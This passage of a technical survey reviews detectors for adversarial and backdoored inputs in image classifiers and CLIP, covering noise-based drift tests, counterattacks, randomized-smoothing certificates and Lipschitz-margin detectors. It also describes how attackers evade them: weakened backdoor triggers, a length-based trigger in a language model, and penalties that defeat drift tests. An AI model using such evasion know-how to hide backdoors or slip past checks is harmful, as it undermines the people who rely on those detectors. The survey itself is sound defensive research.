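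Other detectors test for the same stability in different ways. *SCALE-UP* (2023) multiplies all the pixel values and finds that triggered images keep their labels more consistently than clean ones. *IBD-PSC* (2024) instead amplifies some of the network's parameters and checks whether the confidence stays steady, which raises fewer false alarms than checking only the label. Counting votes lacks this advantage because it uses only the labels.

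How well these methods work depends on whether the trigger survives the disturbance. *STEP* (2026) tested the blending method on a speaker-recognition network. For triggers that add a sound to the recording, the method rated a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one at least 99.97% of the time. For two triggers that alter the recording in other ways, such as changing its emotional tone, this figure was about 76%, where 50% is chance. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of a text as the trigger for a language model. The blending method adds text, so it exposes the backdoor only when the added text pushes the input past the attacker's length threshold.

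An attacker can also avoid detection by weakening a trigger on purpose. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) describes triggers that succeed less often and break down quickly under disturbance, so triggered inputs have about the same entropy as clean ones.

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) returns to Gaussian noise but uses it to inspect a whole network before deployment. It takes one clean image from each of the K classes, measures each image's vote shares under noise, averages each class's share across the images and records the largest average. In a normal network with four classes, each image's votes go mainly to its own label, so the largest average is about 0.25. If a robust trigger lies a short distance from every image, noise pushes some copies into the target label's region. If the target label gets all the votes from its own image and 0.4 of the votes from each of the other three, its average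 rises to 0.55.

For random triggers with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.75, this test detected 98% of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and wrongly flagged 6% of normal ones. On Tiny ImageNet, it detected 72% and wrongly flagged 10%. Xiang and colleagues also prove that the test is guaranteed to detect a trigger that is short enough and survives noise well enough.

WaNet, a backdoor with subtle triggers that differ from image to image, escapes the test because its triggers do not survive noise. For the same reason, an ordinary majority vote over 1,024 noisy copies sharply reduced the attack's success on two datasets, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. The original warning sign applies again to such triggers, because the label the network gives the image often fails to win the vote.

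## CLIP image models, where weak and strong noise give opposite signals

Under weak noise, an ordinary attack on CLIP, a widely used image model, can make a label unusually stable, as a hidden trigger does. Under stronger noise, adversarial images become less stable than clean ones. A detector for CLIP therefore needs a suitable noise level, which determines whether it should flag images above or below its stability threshold.

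### From votes to drift

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images so that the embeddings of an image and its matching text point in similar directions. To classify a photograph, the user writes a description for each possible label, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP returns the label whose description has the highest cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings) to the image. The user can change the list of labels without retraining.

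Drift is the distance that the image's embedding moves when the defender adds noise. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, express it as a fraction of the embedding's length:

drift(x) = ‖e(x + η) − e(x)‖ / ‖e(x)‖

Here e(x) is the image embedding and η is uniform noise, which changes each pixel value by a random amount between −r and r. The noise has standard deviation σ = r/√3, so σ is only about 0.009 when r = 4/255.

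Like the vote margin, drift measures stability without using the true label, and high drift corresponds to a narrow margin. But the two can disagree, because drift ignores the labels altogether. Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.25 to "wolf", and the two descriptions have a similarity of 0.8. For an embedding of length 1, the boundary between the labels is 0.05/√(2 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.079 away, so a smaller drift cannot change "dog" to "wolf". A drift of 0.5 can, but only if enough of the movement is towards "wolf".

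Drift also needs less computation, since a single noisy copy gives a usable estimate. It changes smoothly with the input, so an attacker can follow its gradient directly.

### Adversarial images that move less than clean ones

Xing and colleagues attacked CLIP with PGD at a budget of 1/255 and measured the drift of 100 images from each of 16 datasets, including ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and sets of pets, food, cars, satellite photographs and tissue slides. Under uniform noise of 1/255 or 4/255, the adversarial images drifted unusually little, which Xing and colleagues call "false stability". Under stronger noise, drift rose steadily for clean images but disproportionately for adversarial ones.

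They used low drift to decide which images to correct:

1. Add uniform noise of up to 4/255 and measure the drift.
2. If the drift is 0.2 or more, classify the noisy copy and stop.
3. Otherwise, take two gradient steps that push the embedding as far as possible from where it started, changing no pixel value by more than 4/255. Classify the result.

Step 3, which they call a counterattack, uses the attacker's own method to move the image out of the region where the attack left it. Across the 16 datasets, the system raised average accuracy on adversarial images from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered it on clean images from 61.5% to 59.8%. At an attack budget of 4/255, with five counterattack steps, accuracy on adversarial images rose from 0.1% to 20.6%, and clean accuracy fell to 56.0%.

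These figures measure the drift test and the counterattack together. Changing the threshold helps separate their effects, because a higher threshold sends more images to the counterattack. The table shows average accuracy at the smaller attack budget.

| Drift below which the system counterattacks | Adversarial images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Never (noise only) | 3.9% | 61.6% |
| 0.1 | 18.1% | 61.5% |
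| 0.2 | 39.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.3 | 43.9% | 54.2% |
| 0.4 | 44.5% | 47.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 kept 87% of the gain on adversarial images but only 13% of the loss on clean ones. Low drift therefore distinguished the two groups in this experiment.

But one threshold did not suit every dataset. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was the same as with noise alone, so the test probably selected almost no clean images. On ImageNet, the counterattack lowered clean accuracy by 10 percentage points, and by 25 points with five steps.

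The attacker in these experiments knew CLIP's weights but not the defence. An appendix describes an attack on the counterattack but gives no results. This attack approximates the counterattack by a single gradient step so that the attacker can differentiate through it, but it leaves out the drift test. An attacker who included the test could raise the drift above 0.2, and the system would then add only weak noise, which hardly helps.

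### Why weak noise may have little effect

Xing and colleagues explain false stability with a linear approximation. For weak noise,

e(x + η) ≈ e(x) + Jη

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. They argue that PGD has already followed the directions in which the embedding responds most strongly, so random noise has little further effect.

For uniform noise, the expected squared movement is r²/3 times the sum of the squared entries of J. False stability therefore means the embedding is less sensitive overall at the adversarial image than at a clean one. An attack that follows steep directions until the loss levels off could plausibly reach such a point, but the argument doesn't prove this.

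The same linear approximation makes drift proportional to the noise for both clean and adversarial images, so it cannot produce a reversal. A reversal requires the higher-order terms, which describe the network's curvature and grow faster than the linear term as the noise increases.

Xing and colleagues contrast their result with that of Wu and colleagues, who found adversarial images more vulnerable to small noise than clean images. Much of the conflict comes from the choice of attack. The noise Wu and colleagues added mainly undid attacks that stop early, such as RayS, which queries the network and tends to stop at its first success. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the noise raised accuracy after RayS from 0.04% to 79%. Xing and colleagues measured drift after PGD, which the same noise almost never undid.

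The two papers also used different measures, as Wu and colleagues counted labels and Xing and colleagues measured embeddings. An image just past the boundary can lose its wrong label when its embedding drifts very slightly, so it could look vulnerable in the label counts but stable in the embeddings.

### Stronger noise reverses the order

In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan measured drift over a much wider range of noise. At weak noise, adversarial images again drifted slightly less than clean ones. As the noise increased, the drift curves for clean and adversarial images crossed, and adversarial images then drifted much more. The graphs show the crossing, but the paper doesn't state the noise level where it happens. Their weak-noise test worked best at 2/255 and their main strong-noise test used 24/255, so on their model the crossing probably lies between those levels.

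The reversal appeared under uniform and Gaussian noise, and with PGD budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. It also appeared when the attack ignored the labels and pushed the image features away from their original values. Strong changes to an image's colours or geometry also moved adversarial embeddings more than clean ones. The 13 datasets were eight specialised collections, ImageNet and four of its variants, such as one made up of sketches.

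Malik and colleagues then replaced the low-drift trigger with a high-drift one. They add uniform noise of 24/255 to one copy of the image and start the counterattack if the drift exceeds 0.85. They don't divide the drift by the embedding's length, so this threshold is not directly comparable with 0.2. The table gives averages over the eight specialised datasets, and the attack is 100-step PGD with a budget of 4/255.

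| Images counterattacked | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Average | Clean images counterattacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.3% | 70.9% | 46.1% | 100% |
| Those with low drift under weak noise | 61.7% | 69.7% | 65.7% | Over 25% |
| Those with high drift under strong noise | 73.2% | 69.6% | 71.4% | Under 10% |

Malik and colleagues report no detection rates, but their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. Without a correction, CLIP labelled almost none of the adversarial images correctly. About 98% of the adversarial images that the counterattack could correct must have triggered it under either test. If the other adversarial images behaved similarly, both tests detected about 98% of them overall. In that case, an alarm from the strong-noise test would multiply the odds of an attack by about ten, compared with less than four for the weak-noise test.

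Other defences also improved when applied only to images with high drift. One of these averages the embeddings of several noisy copies and moves the original embedding towards, or past, that average. Restricting it in this way raised the average of clean and adversarial accuracy from 64.6% to 72.8% at one setting. On ImageNet and its variants, the average for the counterattack rose from 56.1% to 66.2%.

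There are two reasons to expect more false alarms on other datasets. First, Malik and colleagues chose the noise level and threshold on the same eight datasets as their main results, which required adversarial images. Second, when they added the drift test and counterattack to a third defence, clean accuracy fell from 55.0% to 43.7% on satellite photographs, but by no more than 1.2 points on any of the other seven datasets.

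### What happens to the votes

Strong noise also changed CLIP's labels. Adding uniform noise of 48/255 to every image raised adversarial accuracy from 0.01% to 60.5%. The true label's average vote share on adversarial images was therefore about 0.6, which leaves at most 0.4 for the wrong label that CLIP gave without noise, so the signed margin of that wrong label must have averaged −0.21 or less.

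The same noise reduced clean accuracy from 76.1% to about 65.5%. A detector that flagged any label change on a single noisy copy would therefore have caught at least 60.5% of these attacks and wrongly flagged at least 10.6% of clean images.

Weak noise gives no such signal. In Xing and colleagues' experiments, uniform noise of 4/255 left accuracy at about 0.1% on images attacked with the same budget. The true label received almost no votes, and the low drift suggests that most noisy copies kept the wrong label. A vote-margin test at that noise level would probably accept these images.

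### A geometric account

Malik and colleagues attribute the reversal to the shape of CLIP's embedding space. In their account, clean images occupy a broad region where nearby embeddings have similar meanings, so noise moves them gradually. An attack pushes an image into a small, isolated region outside the clean one. Weak noise doesn't move the image out of this small region, so its embedding drifts little. Strong noise does, and the embedding moves a long way back towards the clean region.

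They support this by comparing embeddings. As the noise increased, the embeddings of noisy adversarial images moved closer to those of noisy clean images. Under strong noise, the two groups' movements also largely overlapped on a two-dimensional plot.

That overlap can explain high drift without assuming a small trap. Suppose strong noise sends a clean image and its adversarial version to the same embedding, a distance c from the clean one, and the attack had moved the embedding by a distance a. If the two movements are perpendicular, the drift of the adversarial image is

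√(a² + c²)

With c = 0.7 and a = 0.8, the drift is 1.06, above a threshold of 0.85. High drift then mostly reflects how far the attack moved the embedding. Explaining the low drift under weak noise still requires the trap.

On this reading, the drift test should do poorly against attacks that stop just past the boundary. In the earlier example, "wolf" was only 0.079 away from "dog", and an attack that moved the embedding that far would raise the drift only from 0.700 to 0.704. Such attacks leave the narrowest vote margins when the boundary is nearly flat, so the drift test could miss the attacks that a vote-margin test catches best. The main experiments used PGD, which usually goes well past the boundary.

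The separation largely disappeared on FARE and DeltaCLIP, two adversarially trained versions of CLIP. Clean and adversarial images drifted by similar amounts at every noise level, and adding noise did not restore the correct labels. Adversarial training keeps the two embeddings close together, so a is small and there is little extra drift to detect.

Xing and colleagues found that this training also made embeddings far less sensitive to noise in general, so they measured drift with the original CLIP network when they defended adversarially trained models. The counterattack then added 14 percentage points to FARE's accuracy on adversarial images, but only two to three points on two other models.

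### Choosing the noise level and the side to flag

The invented figures below show how one clean image and its adversarial version might behave, with embeddings of length 1. The low-drift rule flags values below 0.2 and the high-drift rule flags values above 0.85.

| Uniform noise | Clean drift | Adversarial drift | Flagged by the low-drift rule | Flagged by the high-drift rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
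| 2/255 | 0.25 | 0.12 | Adversarial | Neither |
| 8/255 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither | Neither |
| 24/255 | 0.70 | 1.00 | Neither | Adversarial |
| 64/255 | 1.05 | 1.10 | Neither | Both |

At 8/255, no threshold separates the two images. At 64/255, the noise destroys so much of the picture that even the clean image's embedding moves a long way. Malik and colleagues saw a similar limit when very strong Gaussian noise lowered clean and adversarial accuracy until they were nearly equal.

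A defender can use clean images to find the noise level at which the model no longer recognises the picture, and to set a false positive rate on either side, but not to find which side attacks will fall on. That requires testing several attacks on the model in use, because a σ that works for one model may lie near the crossing for another. Noise levels also need to be converted to standard deviations before they are compared. Malik and colleagues used a threshold of 0.85 both for uniform noise of 24/255, which has a standard deviation of 0.054, and for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.12. The counterattack's average accuracy was 71.4% with the uniform noise and 70.2% with the Gaussian noise.

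A detector could flag an image that drifts unusually little under weak noise or unusually far under strong noise. If each rule flags 1% of clean images, together they flag at most 2%. An attacker would then have to match the drift of clean images at both noise levels.

Small changes to an image's geometry can act like strong noise. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, measure how far the embedding moves when they rotate, shift or rescale the image slightly, sometimes with added blur, weak noise or colour changes. A 4% shift looks minor but moves a 224-pixel-wide image by nine pixels, which can change many pixel values substantially. On ImageNet, the embedding's average drift under these changes rose steadily with the attack budget, so Kim and Um strengthen the counterattack when drift is high.

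Kim and Um replaced this measure with the weak-noise trigger and found that their defence became much less robust. They conclude that movement under noise cannot reflect the structured distortion of an attack. The results of Malik and colleagues suggest a narrower explanation, that the noise was too weak and that, with stronger noise, the trigger should have flagged the opposite side.

A trained detector can learn from examples which side of the threshold indicates an attack. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each image with 70 general descriptions, grouped into categories such as animals and vehicles. It summarises the similarities in 43 numbers and trains a small network on those numbers. Two of them measure how much the image's embedding and the similarities change under slight shifts, blur and contrast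 changes.

In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the basic category statistics caught 74.1% of PGD images at a false positive rate of 5%. Adding the two stability measures raised this to 88.3%, a larger gain than from any other single group of features. The full set caught 92.9%. This supports stability as a useful signal for CLIP, but the network may use both high and low values together with other features, so the result doesn't show whether a simple threshold should flag high or low stability.

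### Stronger attacks and attacks on the detector

Later tests of the original counterattack gave very different results. On ten datasets, Kim and Um measured 6.8% accuracy after 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a version of AutoAttack at the same budget and measured at most 0.6% accuracy in each of four groups of datasets. But Malik and colleagues measured 69.7% after 100 steps of PGD. They used a larger CLIP model with different training data and had tuned the weak-noise test for that model, so the counterattack's success seems to depend heavily on the model and settings.

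None of these attacks targeted the drift test. The appendix to *Beyond False Stability* states that the attacker knows the public CLIP model but not the defence. Malik and colleagues consider this setting appropriate because the strong noise serves only as a detection signal, but an attacker who knew about the defence would have good reason to target that signal. The paper also tests three other attacks that leave drift out of their objective, including one that averages gradients over random draws. These attacks lowered the counterattack's average accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

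Such an attacker could add a penalty for drift above 0.85 to the usual loss and average it over noisy copies. To evade a two-sided test, the attacker could match the drift of a clean image at each noise level, as earlier attackers matched the scores of real images to defeat the log-odds test.

Attacks on related detectors suggest this could work. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector gave a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one 95% to 99.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another set of photographs. When the attack also targeted the detector, that rate fell to an average of 79% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on STL-10.

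Wang and colleagues defend CLIP by editing one layer so that adversarial images produce a large internal response, then correcting the images that do. Their defence also relies on a score and a threshold, though it does not use random noise to detect attacks. When the attack included a penalty for high scores, accuracy on adversarial ImageNet images fell from 39.6% to 27.2%. With a penalty ten times as heavy, accuracy fell only to 34.7%, because the attack became too weak at changing the label. The attack ran for only ten steps and combined both goals in one sum, so a better search might lower accuracy further.

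Kim and Um also let the attacker differentiate through their whole defence, including the part that measures drift. Average accuracy was 17.5% under this attack, compared with 45.2% under PGD aimed at CLIP alone.

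## Detectors that prove a limited attacker must leave a narrow margin

A proof can rule out any attack whose perturbation stays within a stated length, including attacks that no experiment has tested. For votes under Gaussian noise, the proof relies on a limit to how fast a label's vote share can change as the input moves.

### How fast a wrong label can gain votes

Salman and colleagues proved this limit by converting each vote share into a number of standard deviations with Φ⁻¹. When the input moves by δ, the converted share of any label c changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ:

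|Φ⁻¹(p_c(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(p_c(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖/σ

The converted vote share changes fastest when the decision boundary is flat, which is also the worst case for the certified radius. The conversion matters because a similar limit on how fast the unconverted share can change is much weaker, and would give a certified radius of at most 0.63σ even for a unanimous vote.

Suppose the true label has a vote share of p on the clean input. The wrong labels together have 1 − p, so no single one can start above that. After a perturbation of length ε, the share of any wrong label is therefore at most

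Φ(ε/σ − Φ⁻¹(p))

The table gives this limit at σ = 0.5.

| Perturbation length | True label starts at 0.80 | True label starts at 0.95 | True label starts at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | >0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

If the winning label gets 95% of the vote on a clean input, the certified radius is 0.82, so a perturbation of length 1.0 may change the winning label. But the new label can get at most 64% of the vote. A detector that accepts a label only if it has at least 90% of the vote will catch every change of label caused by a perturbation of length up to about 1.46.

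This holds for every perturbation of that length, even if the attacker knows the classifier, the noise level and the threshold. It also protects a system that reports the base classifier's label f(x), as long as the detector checks the vote share of that label.

### A detection distance of twice the certified radius

When an input arrives, the defender doesn't know what share the true label had before any attack. But the defender can promise to protect only the clean inputs that the detector would accept. Let τ be the smallest vote share it accepts, with τ above one half. An accepted clean input then has p ≥ τ, and an attacker needs a wrong label to reach τ as well. Setting the limit above equal to τ gives a guaranteed detection distance of

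2σΦ⁻¹(τ)

This formula follows from the lemma, though Salman and colleagues do not state it. A geometric argument also leads to it. A label with a share of at least τ wins the vote everywhere within σΦ⁻¹(τ) of the input. If the clean and attacked inputs both pass the test with different labels, the balls of that radius around them cannot overlap, so the inputs must be at least twice the radius apart. With a flat boundary, the minimum distance is exactly twice the radius, which is why the attacker in the earlier example had to double the perturbation to match the clean vote.

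The same guarantee applies to a threshold on the vote margin. For a given margin m, the certified radius is smallest when two labels take all the votes, which gives the leading label a share of (1 + m)/2. A margin threshold of 0.8 therefore guarantees the same distance, 1.28 at σ = 0.5, as a share threshold of 0.90.

Halving the noise level to 0.25 would require a share threshold of about 0.995 for the same distance. More noise allows a lower threshold but makes clean images harder to classify. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) found a similar conflict in practice. The settings that gave high certified robustness were very different from those that stopped real attacks while preserving accuracy.

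### The price in refused inputs

Published certified accuracies show how many clean images such a detector would accept. To guarantee detection up to a distance of 1.0, it must refuse every image with a certified radius below 0.5. The images it accepts and labels correctly are exactly those counted in certified accuracy at 0.5.

The table applies this conversion to the results Salman and colleagues report for the best classifier at each radius. "Noise" means the classifiers Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images. "Noise and attacks" means classifiers Salman and colleagues also trained on adversarial images. For CIFAR-10, they added pre-training and extra unlabelled images.

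| Guaranteed detection distance | Certified radius required | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, noise and attacks | ImageNet, noise | ImageNet, noise and attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 43% | 63% | 49% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 22% | 37% | 37% | 45% |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 13% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 19% | 28% |

Letting a classifier refuse inputs still helps. Against perturbations of length 1.0, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers in the table can guarantee the right label for 37% of images. With a detector, they can guarantee for 63% of images that the clean version gets the right label and no attacked version gets a wrong one. The detector refuses or mislabels the other 37% of clean images, so a service with mostly clean traffic would need a way to handle refusals with little extra work.

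The guarantee is also weak for perturbations measured in the ℓ∞ norm. A budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74 on a 32-by-32 colour image, which requires a certified radius of 0.87. At that radius, the detector would correctly accept between 37% and 52% of clean CIFAR-10 images. On a 224-by-224 image, the same budget allows a length of up to 12.2, far beyond any distance in the table. Attacks with longer perturbations, such as the Shadow Attack, are outside the guarantee.

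Sampling adds a small chance of error. If an attacked image has a true share of exactly 0.90, it will get at least 930 of 1,000 votes less than once in a thousand tries. A defender enforcing a threshold of 0.90 can therefore require 930 votes. But if the defender draws new noise each time, an attacker who resubmits the image a thousand times has a fair chance of passing once.

The detector is much easier to set off than to evade. At σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.18 may be enough to lower a clean image's share from 0.95 to below 0.90, while getting a wrong label past the detector takes a length of at least 1.46.

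### Uncertain copies and average confidence

The closest published result puts the refusal inside the vote. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, let the base classifier answer "uncertain" on any noisy copy where its class probabilities are too spread out. "Uncertain" then competes as an extra label, and the system refuses the input if it wins. Let p_u be its share, p_A the share of the winning ordinary label and p_B the share of the next ordinary label. No other ordinary label can win the vote within

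(σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A + p_u) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Suppose σ = 0.25 and the shares are 0.80 for the top label, 0.12 for "uncertain" and 0.05 for the runner-up. The system cannot return a different label within a distance of 0.38. It is guaranteed to return the current label only within 0.25, because beyond that "uncertain" might win. Däubener and colleagues certify both distances, and the shorter one protects against attackers who want to cause refusals.

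On CIFAR-10, they report distances up to 20.93% larger than without refusals. But the share of images certified at any given distance rose by at most 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 points on ImageNet. They set the uncertainty level so that refusals reduced accuracy on clean validation images by at most 1%. The threshold on vote shares reaches twice as far because it refuses many more inputs.

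Votes also ignore how confident the network is on each copy. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 95% of noisy copies get the same label, but on each of those copies the label's probability is only slightly higher than the next one's. The certified radius is large even though the network's confidence is low. The paper therefore averages the network's class probabilities over the noise and proves a limit on how far that average can move.

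An average alone gives a weak guarantee. Suppose a label has a probability of 0.55 on every noisy copy. The average is 0.55, and because the probability is the same everywhere, no perturbation can change it. But the same average could also come from a probability of 1 on 55% of copies and 0 on the rest, and then a short perturbation could lower it below one half. Kumar and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by using the full distribution of probabilities. If a label's probability exceeds s on at most a fraction p_s of copies, its average after a perturbation of length ε is at most

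s + (1 − s) × Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_s) + ε/σ)

Suppose a wrong label's probability exceeds 0.2 on no more than 5% of the noisy copies of a clean image. Its average probability is then at most 0.24. With noise of σ = 0.5, an attack of length ε = 1.0 could raise that average to at most 0.90 if the bound is computed from the average alone, or 0.71 if it is computed from the distribution. A detector that required an average confidence of 0.75 would therefore catch any attack of that length on this image. Kumar and colleagues proved limits in both directions but tested only the limit on how far the winning label's confidence can fall. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the distribution gave significantly larger certified radii.

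### Why detection reaches twice as far

The factor of two is not specific to voting. As an earlier section described, Tramèr proved that a detector robust at distance ε yields a slow classifier robust at ε/2. He also proved the converse. Starting from a classifier that is robust at ε/2, the detector works as follows:

1. Classify the input.
2. Search everything within ε/2 of it for an input with a different label.
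3. If the search finds one, refuse the input. Otherwise, return the label.

Suppose an attacked input within ε of the original passes this test with a wrong label. The point halfway between the two is within ε/2 of both. The classifier must give this point the wrong label, because the search around the attacked input found no other label. But it must also give the point the right label, because it is robust around the original. This is a contradiction, so no such attacked input can pass the test.

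Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. If valid messages are far enough apart, a damaged message cannot be mistaken for another valid one, and a message with half as much damage is still closest to the original.

Both of Tramèr's constructions are impractical because they require a complete search of a region around the input, which is an intractable optimisation problem for a neural network. In the detector, a certificate can replace the search by proving that no different label exists within a given radius. The detector based on vote shares gets this certificate from smoothing. It may refuse more inputs than a complete search would, because the real distance to a different label can be larger than the certified radius.

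The plausibility check described earlier still applies even though Tramèr's classifier is slow. The classifier uses extra computation only when it labels an input, and it needs no more training data than the detector. Evidence from robust training suggests that robustness is limited by a lack of data rather than computation, so a slow classifier far better than any known one would be nearly as surprising as a fast one. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector's reported results implied at least 75% robust accuracy for perturbations of ℓ2 length 2.9. By the theorem, a classifier could then reach 75% for perturbations half as long, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another detector's tests on handwritten digits allowed perturbations longer than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace the image with one of a different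 digit.

Tramèr concludes that such claims either imply an unrecognised breakthrough in classification or are wrong. Most of the papers he surveyed had not tested their detectors against attacks designed for them. Detectors with proofs do not show this gap between detection and classification. One had a certified accuracy of 37% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at half that budget. When the detector's budget was 16/255 and the classifier's was again half, the figures were 32% and 33%.

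### The same argument for the logit margin

A detector can avoid sampling if it has a limit on how fast the network's raw class scores change. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use such a limit for the logit margin, the gap between the two highest scores. Let L be the network's Lipschitz constant, which means that moving the input by a distance d moves the list of scores by at most Ld. If x is a clean input, x̂ = x + δ has a different label, and q is the logit margin, then

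q(x̂) ≤ cL‖δ‖ − q(x)

For ℓ2 perturbations, c = √2. The original label leads the new one by at least q(x) on the clean input and trails it by at least q(x̂) on the attacked input, so the attack must change the difference between their scores by at least q(x) + q(x̂). That difference can change at most √2 times as fast as the list of scores. With L = 1, a perturbation of length 0.5 and a clean margin of 0.30, the wrong label can lead by at most 0.41.

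The defender knows only that q(x) is not negative. Zhang and colleagues therefore flag every input with a margin below √2Lε, which is guaranteed to catch every successful attack within the budget. They tested this on SortNet, a network designed to have L = 1. On CIFAR-10, the false positive rate was 10.5% at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0. The paper's discussion gives 35–41% for this detector at 0.5, but in its results table those figures belong to two other detectors without the full guarantee.

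The paper compares this with SortNet's own rule, which flags inputs with a certified radius below ε and had a false positive rate of 59.0% at ε = 0.3. But by the paper's own formula, the certified radius is q/(√2L), so the two rules should flag the same inputs. The paper does not explain why their false positive rates differ. The rates would roughly agree if SortNet's radius had been calculated with c = 2, the value for ℓ∞ perturbations.

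The lemma also allows a lower threshold. Since q(x) + q(x̂) is at most √2Lε, the two margins cannot both exceed √2Lε/2. A detector that flags margins up to √2Lε/2 therefore catches every attack whose clean input it does not flag. At ε = 1.0, this would reduce SortNet's false positive rate from 95.0% to about 58.5%, the rate that Zhang and colleagues measured at half the budget.

### What the practical detectors compute

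For ordinary networks, the provable values of L are too large to be useful. Smoothing avoids this problem because the limit on vote shares depends only on σ and holds for any network. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate L separately for each input, so they can use pre-trained networks without retraining or sampling.

Their basic detector attacks the incoming input z itself. It takes up to ten gradient steps away from z's label, stays within ε of z and stops if the label changes. Let z′ be the result, and let q(z′) be the lead that z's label still has there, which is negative if the label has changed. The detector estimates L as

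L′ = ( q(z) − q(z′) ) / ( √2 ε )

and flags the input if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 L′ε. Substituting the first formula into the second cancels q(z) and leaves q(z′) ≤ 0. The basic detector therefore flags an input exactly when its own short attack changes the label or reaches a tie.

This rule makes sense because the clean original of an attacked input lies within ε of it and has a different label. A complete search would therefore always find a label change, although ten gradient steps may miss it. The false alarms are the clean images that a ten-step attack can fool.

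The second detector adds what Zhang and colleagues call a local centroid, z̃. It takes ten gradient steps in the opposite direction, towards inputs where z's label has a larger lead. An attacked input starts near the boundary, so it should have further to go. The detector estimates L from z̃ and z′, and flags the input if

‖z̃ − z‖ ≥ ( q(z̃) + q(z′) ) / ( √2 L′ ) − ε

For the same z′, this centroid detector also flags every input whose label the short attack changes. This helps explain why the two detectors usually have similar false positive rates.

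### A certificate that the defender cannot check

With a valid global value of L, the guarantee covers every attack within the budget. With an estimate, it covers only attacked inputs for which the estimate is high enough. For the basic detector, L′ must be at least

L* = ( q(x̂) + q(x) ) / ( √2 ‖x̂ − x‖ )

This formula contains the clean input x, so researchers who made the attack can calculate L*, but a defender who has received only x̂ cannot. The centroid detector's condition also contains x. A defender using either detector therefore cannot tell whether a particular decision has a guarantee.

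The certificate also adds little for the researchers. To calculate L′, they must run the detector on the attacked image, and that run already shows whether the detector raises an alarm. The certificate does not extend to a different attack on the same image, because that attack would have its own L′ and L*. The reported percentage of certified attacks describes the attacks the researchers tested, so it is not a lower bound on the detection rate for future attacks.

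### Detection rates and false positives

The table gives results for the centroid detector. Attacks on the adversarially trained network used PGD, and the others used a basic iterative version of the gradient sign method. "Certified" is the percentage of successful attacks that met the condition above.

| Dataset and network | Budget ε | Detection rate | False positive rate | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
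| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.05 | 100% | 15.6% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 99.2% | 7.6% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16, adversarially trained | 0.5 | 99.6% | 32.2% | not reported |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 99.7% | 9.4% | 63.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 99.8% | 53.5% | 76.3% |
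| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 63.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 77.5% |

Across both detectors and all the budgets tested on the ordinary VGG16, 62% to 83% of attacks met the condition. But detecting every attack is of little use when the detector also flags almost every clean image. At ε = 0.5, an alarm on the ordinary VGG16 multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.07. Adversarial training raises this factor to about three because it moves clean images further from the boundary, which makes it harder for the detector's own attack to change their predicted class.

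The centroid detector's strongest result is for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, at ε = 0.1, where an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 28. The best earlier detector in that comparison caught 89.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 11.2%. But at a budget of 0.5 or more, the centroid detector had more false positives than the earlier one.

A budget of 0.1 is very small for ImageNet. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, it would change each value by about one fifteenth of a brightness step, too little to survive saving the image in the usual format. An attacker can concentrate the change, for example by altering 100 values by about 2.6 steps each. Even so, the strongest attack Zhang and colleagues tried at this budget fooled ResNet-50 on only 14% of images.

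They also tested the detectors on ℓ∞ perturbations of CIFAR-10 images. At a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size, the centroid detector caught every attack but also flagged 90.5% of clean images.

### Attacks aimed at the detectors

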